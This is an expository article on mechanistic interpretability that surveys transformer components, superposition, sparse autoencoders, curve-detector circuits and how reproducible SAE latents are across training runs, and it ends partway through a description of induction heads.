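# Cataloguing and comparing the internal structures of neural networks

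## What is described inside a trained network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of other numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them in many small steps, using gradient descent, so that the network's outputs on example inputs come closer to the correct ones. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers but not what each unit inside them responds to.

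Some units in a trained network respond to things a person can name, such as curved lines or dog heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. Part of this work is description. Researchers pick out parts of the network, sort them, look for the same parts in other networks and watch them form during training. Such a part is called a *component*, whether it is a single unit, a group of units or a pattern of activity spread over many units.

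### A small transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a form suited to studying its parts, which a model with a single block is enough to illustrate. Suppose the text so far is "keep this in" and the model has to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one).

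First, an embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each of the three tokens into a vector of, say, 128 numbers. These vectors are the start of the *residual stream*. Each later layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Next comes an attention layer, which consists of several *attention heads* running in parallel. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. For positions $i$ and $j$ it computes a weight $A_{ij}$, and then

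$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i.$$

The weights come from $A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$, where softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. When processing "in", a useful head for this example would put most of its weight on "keep" and add a vector to the stream at "in" that makes "mind" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues point out that $A$ determines which positions the head draws on, while the product $W_O W_V$ separately determines what it carries over from them.

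After that comes an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time. This is where the *neurons* are. An MLP layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions, so 512 here. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream, adds a constant and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative; that cutting-off is the ReLU function. A second matrix turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers and adds them to the stream. Finally an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the whole calculation is

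$$\text{scores}_i = W_U\Big(x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i + m_i\Big),$$

where $m_i$ is the MLP's contribution. If you delete everything in the brackets except $x_i$, you are left with $W_U W_E$, a model with no layers that has only the present token to go on. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

The numbers that change with the input are the *activations*, and the vectors of activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs are its *representation*. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are at least a natural place to look for parts. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. If it is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so a single coordinate of the stream is not a promising candidate for a part.

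### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much of the vocabulary for parts comes from work on an older kind of network, the convolutional network, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) mainly studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories.

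They define a *feature* as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number computed from it. *Feature* can also mean the property that the number tracks, such as "there is a curve here". They take a network's features to correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction can be a single neuron or a mix, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another.

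Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This makes connections harder to trace, because a link between two neurons with five features each amounts to 25 links between features.

One proposed cause of neurons that respond to unrelated features is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues give the example of InceptionV1, which has a car-detecting neuron and, in the next layer, spreads its signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

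A toy example shows how a network can store more features than it has neurons, and when this fails. Suppose two neurons, allowed to go negative to keep the arithmetic simple, store three features as unit vectors at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come out at half strength. So the scheme works as long as features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once, as with cars and dogs, which seldom appear in the same small patch of a photograph.

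Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

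The tool that Bricken and colleagues used to pull overlapping features apart is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ a unit vector in activation space, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the strength with which entry $i$ is active. An encoder computes the strengths:

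$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i.$$

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the reconstruction, the loss is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|.$$

The second term (the L1 penalty) discourages having many entries active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each entry $i$ is a *latent*, the whole list is the *dictionary*, and the length of the list is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

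A long vector cannot in general be recovered from a short one, but here it can be because the long one is mostly zeros. Stronger algorithms exist for this, but Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker one, partly because a very powerful method might recover features that the network itself cannot use. They call the results "features". "Latents" is a more cautious term, because researchers dispute whether they are real parts of the network.

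In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a larger $\lambda$, the latent that responded to both grew weaker and the other two grew stronger. This suggests, though from only one neuron, that the latent responding to both was a failure of the SAE.

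### Circuits and ablation

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a small circuit in InceptionV1 ends in a car detector, which has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes in the output. For example, an experimenter could set the car neuron to zero on every image and count how many cars the network then misclassifies. In a transformer, attention heads are especially simple to ablate because each head's output is one term in a sum, which the experimenter can leave out.

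### Three claims, and a science to go with them

*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that features, which correspond to directions, are the networks' fundamental unit and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously. The third, *universality*, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

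Olah and colleagues call their claims speculative and model them on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also intend their own claims partly as advice on useful ways to look at networks.

In 2020, interpretability researchers had not agreed on what to study or how to judge a result. Some wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and others wanted user studies. Both measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues instead suggest studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making empirical claims about it that can be falsified. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely and test. Claims about a small circuit are easier, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict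 the effect of changing its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such claims cover very little of what the network does.

The comparison with biology depends partly on universality, the hypothesis that similar structures form in different networks. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, people would probably study a few important species rather than cells in general. Likewise, if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to focus on a few important models.

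The comparison moved up in scale the following year. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, describe interpretability as a kind of "anatomy of neural networks" and remark that most work so far had concerned tiny veins. They wanted to know whether networks also have organs. Their candidate comes from networks whose layers divide into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. In InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, one branch holds 96 of the 480 neurons and all 30 of the curve-related ones, which random placement would produce less than once in $10^{20}$ tries. (That branch also uses larger convolutions than its neighbours, which might suit curves. But the matching branch one layer earlier specialises in colour, so the size of the convolution is unlikely to be the whole story.)

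In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) later clarified the terms for such findings. A *motif* is a small pattern that repeats within one network, a *structural phenomenon* is a large-scale property of a network, and universality concerns what repeats across networks. His examples are mostly from vision models, because heavy superposition had made similar structure harder to find in language models.

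### Four tasks and one curve detector

Describing a part of a neural network, classifying it, finding its counterpart in another network and explaining its form are different tasks, just as they are for a zoologist studying a bone. InceptionV1's curve detectors illustrate the differences well because few components have received as much attention.

Neuron 379 in layer mixed3b, or 3b:379 for short, responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one particular orientation. This is a catalogue entry, which names a part and states what it responds to. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) break the description into separate claims, including that the curves themselves cause the firing rather than something that tends to accompany them, that the neuron tolerates changes of colour, brightness and radius, and that it has no second, unrelated function.

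To test the first, Cammarata and colleagues generated images that make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got curves every time. For the second, they drew artificial curves, some of which raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above average. The third is harder to test. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and strong firing was associated with curves. Weak firing is far more common, though, and much of it came from images he had not labelled as curves. When activations are weighted by both size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors (some of the images contained faint curves he had missed) and to misfires on noisy images.

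A list also depends on what counts as an item. Cammarata and colleagues list ten curve neurons in mixed3b, with gaps at some orientations. Gorton found latents that respond to curves at several of those orientations, where no single neuron does.

**Assigning it to a type.** The ten neurons form what *Zoom In* calls a family, a set of features in one layer that detect variations of the same thing. When a photograph that excites 3b:379 is rotated, that neuron's response fades and the next neuron's rises. Detectors for circles and spirals are not part of the family, even though they are built from curve detectors.

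Some neurons are hard to classify. Two layers earlier, small curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. One layer later, neuron 4a:406 resembles an upward-facing curve detector but has odd responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to class it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but they say this is a judgement call.

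Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network beside those of InceptionV1. They call this evidence for universality anecdotal, and more systematic tests have followed. Calling neurons in two networks "the same" requires a criterion, and firing on the same images is a weak one. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would agree on most photographs and still be different features. Olah and colleagues would like to see the feature carefully characterised in each network and, for circuits, the same pattern of weights between matching features.

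Explaining a component means saying how it works and why training produced it. For curve detectors, there is a fairly detailed account of how they work. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, and the weights from one of these to a full curve detector of the same orientation form a 5×5 grid in which the positive values trace out the curve. At each point along the later neuron's arc, a small curve running in the right direction excites it, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set weights by hand on the same principles, without any training, and obtained artificial neurons whose responses approximate those of the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

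InceptionV1 was trained to label photographs correctly, not explicitly to detect curves. Its later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which suggests part of the reason the curve detectors exist. But curve detectors also respond slightly more strongly when a curve has short lines at right angles to it, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing and that appears in many models. They offer several possible explanations without choosing between them. Real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might also help with detecting fur. Or it might have no use of its own and be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

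## Which parts a catalogue should list

A curve detector is easy to list because one neuron does most of the detecting. In most layers, though, researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can describe any. The candidates are neurons, directions, SAE latents and *subspaces*, which are planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents in activation space.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set three conditions for an ideal list. It should be unique, with no variations; complete, with no feature missing; and atomic, with no entry that breaks down into simpler ones. They call units that meet all three conditions *canonical*.

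### Neurons, directions and subspaces

Neurons are unique, because anyone who opens the same model finds the same ones, and complete, because together they carry everything their layer passes on. But many are not atomic. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A direction can pick out a feature that spans many neurons, but there are infinitely many directions, so a catalogue needs a rule for choosing which to list. A researcher can pick a property in advance and search for the direction that tracks it best, but this finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are appealing in large part because they find directions without anyone specifying the properties first.

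Listing single directions also assumes that each feature is one quantity that an input can have more or less of. Days of the week do not fit this well. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024) in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle. In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. Projecting them onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so one number is not enough to distinguish those two. A catalogue would more naturally list the whole plane, or the curve within it (a curve or curved surface of this kind is called a manifold).

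A plane has no preferred axes. Latent strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so an SAE might cover the weekday plane with four latents pointing north, east, south and west. Any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them. Four latents rotated by 20° would work equally well, so two training runs could find the same plane but learn entirely different latents in it.

Subspaces avoid this problem, but there are even more of them to choose from. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a representation and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. This definition is consistent, but the entire layer qualifies as a feature under it, so it does little to shorten the list.

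### How latents split

SAE latents are often easier to describe than neurons, but the list of latents changes with the width of the dictionary. In an example of *feature splitting*, Bricken and colleagues found that one latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses pets to explain this. To put simple numbers on the example, suppose a model has three perpendicular unit directions: $\mathbf{p}$ for pets, $\mathbf{d}$ for dogs and $\mathbf{c}$ for cats. Texts about dogs produce the activation $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d}$, texts about cats produce $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, and the two are equally common.

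With only one latent, the best direction is proportional to $2\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c}$. The latent reconstructs every text as $\mathbf{p}+\tfrac12\mathbf{d}+\tfrac12\mathbf{c}$, with a squared error of ½. It fires on both kinds of text, so a researcher would label it "pet".

With two latents, the best directions are $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt2$ and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt2$. The error falls to zero and each text needs only one latent. But no latent now fires on all pets, so the dictionary no longer has an entry for "pet", although the pet direction is still part of both entries.

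With three latents, the SAE could learn $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ separately. This also gives zero error, but each text then activates two latents with a total strength of 2, compared with $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for the two mixed latents. An L1 penalty therefore still favours the mixtures. The separate directions do better only if the strengths vary independently. For a text that produces $\mathbf{p}+0.2\,\mathbf{d}$, the dog mixture alone can do no better than $0.6\,\mathbf{p}+0.6\,\mathbf{d}$, while the separate latents reconstruct it exactly.

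A related fault is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent survives but has holes in it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from Chanin and colleagues: a latent for words starting with L may stay silent on "lion" because a latent for that particular word fires instead. The pets show how this can happen. If a text has pet strength $z_p$ and cat strength $z_c$, then

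$$z_p\,\mathbf{p} + z_c\,\mathbf{c} = (z_p - z_c)\,\mathbf{p} + z_c\,(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}).$$

Both sides are the same vector. When the two strengths are equal, the pet latent on the right-hand side is zero, so the SAE uses one fewer active latent. Strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE can use the right-hand side only if $z_p$ is never smaller than $z_c$. Absorption can therefore occur without any loss of accuracy only if the specific feature is never stronger than the general one above it.

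### Evidence against a fixed list

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only split what smaller ones already contain. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. An inserted latent lowers the smaller SAE's error if it adds new information, but raises it if it duplicates an existing latent, because the SAE then counts the same information twice.

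Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is a quick way to predict whether a latent from the larger dictionary will help the smaller one. Latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary fell below about 0.7 tended to help. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for "make sure".

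Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can list combinations of parts instead of the parts themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the longer list, even though it contains nothing new. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

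This is good evidence that many latents are partly compounds, but weaker evidence that they are made up entirely of those pieces. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and for now they recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

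Paulo and Belrose held the width fixed and changed only the seed. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

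Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another SAE fires on fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training from different starting points can settle on different solutions.

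The lowest match rate comes from work on pruning, which compresses a model by setting a share of its weights to zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained several SAEs on each of three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and on pruned copies. Between SAEs trained with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The range includes pruned models, but the rates for intact models were also low, at 2.7% for Gemma 3 1B and 2.3% for Llama 3.2 1B.

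Short training probably explains much of this. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from 1.5 million tokens, and the SAEs left 36 to 41% of the variance in the intact models unexplained. Short training may also have affected their comparison of intact and pruned models. At light pruning, 50 to 80% of latents typically matched between the intact model and its pruned copy, and the rarest latents matched best. Borobia and colleagues attribute this pattern to pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, and if both SAEs started from the same random directions, some of the agreement may remain from that shared starting point. Latents that seldom fire get few updates, so they would have moved least.

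### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

When a latent does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may have missed the latent's region of activation space or divided it differently. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. These were *TopK* SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep the $k$ strongest latents on each input (here $k = 64$) and set the rest to zero.

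A latent in one SAE counted as reappearing in another if the other SAE contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Roughly half were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 8 to 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both. Unstable latents also tend to concern spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

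Although the unstable directions change from run to run, they lie in much the same part of activation space. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run also fits those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane, which recreates the weekday problem with twenty features instead of seven. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the agreement between runs on the plane was clearly better than chance.

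How useful this is to a cataloguer depends on the size of the subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions really uses. For unstable latents it was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The subspace contains more than a thousand latents, many of them about spelling. Unlike a plane for the days of the week, it would not make a good entry, at least until somebody finds a principled way to divide it. The artificial data also show only that this mechanism can produce instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

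The control experiment gives stronger support for using reproducibility as a test. On an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, yet automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. A readable description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They assume that atomic features exist and work out what SAEs should then find. Their postulate is a precise form of the *linear representation hypothesis*. For every input $x$, the model's vector $f(x)$ is

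$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i,$$

where the $\mathbf{a}_i$ are $M$ unit directions, the atoms, and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most $K$ of them are above zero for any one input. $M$ can be much larger than the number of dimensions.

The atoms must also satisfy $\lVert A\mathbf{v}\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$, for some fixed $\gamma>0$, whenever $\mathbf{v}$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two descriptions with $K$ nonzero entries each can differ in at most $2K$ places, so this condition guarantees that different descriptions never produce the same vector.

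Their uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with alternatives that reproduce $f$ exactly and meet the same condition. It assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under that assumption, no alternative can reproduce $f$ with fewer than $K$ active entries. An alternative with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ differs only in the order of its entries. The nine-entry list of coloured shapes fails when colour and shape vary in strength separately, so it is not a counterexample.

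Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist. It does give conditions under which a sparse basis is unique, which SAE studies usually lack. Joshi and colleagues observe that training an SAE yields a sparse basis without establishing that it is the only one, and that hidden variables cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without additional structure. In the atomic theory, sparsity and richness provide that structure, so the remaining question is whether real activations have these properties.

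Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and they only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a *recovery principle*. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ then recovers, to a chosen accuracy, every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

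where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary must use the right sparsity $K$ and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and no atom may always appear together with another. (A separate theorem relaxes this last condition for parents and children, such as pets and cats.) Larger dictionaries should thus recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

This guarantee is modest. If an atom's prevalence falls as the inverse square of its rank, the number of atoms covered grows like $\sqrt m$. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms, up to a constant factor. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms.

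Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary persist in all larger ones. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger sizes. Matching latents by when they fire, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

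Second, dictionaries trained on different texts overlap because some atoms are common in both. Across five collections of text, pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Its directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.

The third is that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. This conflicts most directly with earlier thinking about splitting. Peng and colleagues checked it on word beginnings, places and biological species, and on average SAEs recovered every level of each hierarchy best at the two largest widths. For example, with 512 latents, one latent for initial "a" detected 96% of the cases starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best candidate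 detected only 24%, because a separate latent now covered "ab". With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%.

However, this dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs keep as many latents active as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore have more to do with tight sparsity than with width. The pets example also suggests this, since mixed latents do better there by using one fewer active latent. On this view, the Einstein latent is a *molecule*, a learned direction that combines several atoms, and a wide enough dictionary with a loose enough limit should learn those atoms separately. The right limit is hard to set because nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

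Peng and colleagues also think the theory can accommodate curved features. If atoms tend to be active together in the right pattern, their sums can trace a curve even though each atom is a single direction. Peng and colleagues find that small groups of their latents recover curves for dates and colours. The weekday circle might then be several catalogue entries rather than one.

These results seriously challenge the view that latents are arbitrary, but the predictions are loose. They are only that "many" latents should match, and since the constant $C$ is unknown, it is hard to name a percentage that would have refuted them. The tests also cover only embedding models. Peng and colleagues note that a natural next step is to repeat them on the residual stream, where most of the evidence of instability comes from. Finding the same directions in two SAEs also does not establish that the network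 itself uses them.

### Why match rates run from about 1% to about 90%

Studies that change only the seed have reported very different match rates. They also measured different things.

| Study | Model | SAE | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma and Llama, 1–2 billion parameters | TopK, 9,216–18,432 latents | mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1–3.9% |
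| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 latents | same partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | any close latent in another run | 75% on average |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU with L1, 16,384 latents | a close latent in at least 95% of runs | 76–81% |
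| Earlier work cited by Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | ReLU, smaller dictionaries | varies | over 90% |

The pairing method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of forcing a one-to-one pairing, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods select almost identical sets. How reappearances are counted across runs matters more. For the same TopK dictionaries, the average reappearance rate is 75%, but only about half of the latents reappear in nearly every run.

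A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. But directions 45° apart still differ substantially. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell for every type of SAE they tried.

The share of stable latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. With about 62 latents active on average, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. TopK SAEs with 64 active had 52% stable and 10% unstable. The ReLU SAEs gave a more reproducible but less complete list, explaining 83% of the variance against 89% for the TopK SAEs. Sparsity involves a similar trade-off within the TopK family, where raising $k$ from 32 to 80 improved the reconstruction but cut the stable share from 62% to 50%.

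The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries on Pythia overlapped less. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia, so the model and the layer matter too. Longer training helps up to a point, but in GPT-2 the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

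No single run gives a dependable list, so Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of SAEs from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During the extra training, some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. A catalogue built this way could at least list each latent's reappearance rate next to its description, along with the width, sparsity and threshold used to obtain that rate.

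## How neurons and attention heads are sorted into types

Neurons and attention heads are easier to list than SAE latents, but researchers may still disagree about how to sort them. They have described induction heads, name movers, suppression neurons and dozens of other types, and the evidence for assigning a neuron or head to a type differs from one type to the next.

### Four criteria

Researchers mostly sort neurons and attention heads by four criteria. The first is *activation*, which means the inputs that make a component active or, for a head, the positions it attends to. The second is *output*, the tokens the component makes more or less likely. The third is *weights*, or what can be inferred from the component's parameters without running the model on any text. The fourth is *ablation*, which means what the model does worse when the component is removed.

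These ways of sorting heads can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose the small transformer from earlier is given "keep this in" with a start-of-text marker in front. At "in", one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "keep", whose value vector has length 5. The contributions then have sizes 0.09 and 0.5. By its attention, the head would be classed as attending to the start of the text, but by its output, it would be classed as using "keep" to make "mind" more likely. Its weights might also map "France" to "Paris", which this prompt would not reveal. And if other heads already make "mind" likely enough, ablating this one may not change the model's answer.

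The lopsided attention in this example is realistic. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read novels. About 60% of the attention went to *sinks*, mainly tokens near the start of the text. Oskin interprets attention to a sink as a sign that the head has nothing useful to add.

Activation and ablation results also conflict for real heads. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, gave GPT-2 short sentences in which a word such as "doctor" appears twice. Head 1 in layer 0 (L0H1) attended from the second occurrence to the first with an average weight of 0.478, compared with 0.003 from words that appeared only once to a random earlier position. This pattern suggests that L0H1 detects repeated words, but ablating it and similar heads changed how the model processed new words as well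 as repeated ones, so detecting repeats is probably only part of what these heads do.

### The induction head

The best-known type of head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Nadia Okafor" and later reaches "Nadia" again, and that each name is one token. An *induction head* makes "Okafor" more likely to come next, and it needs help from an earlier layer:

1. At "Okafor", a *previous-token head* attends to "Nadia" and adds a vector to the residual stream that records which token came before.
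2. At the second "Nadia", the induction head compares the current token with these records. "Okafor" matches because its record contains "Nadia", so the attention goes to "Okafor" and not to the first "Nadia".
3. The induction head copies what it attends to, which raises the score of "Okafor".

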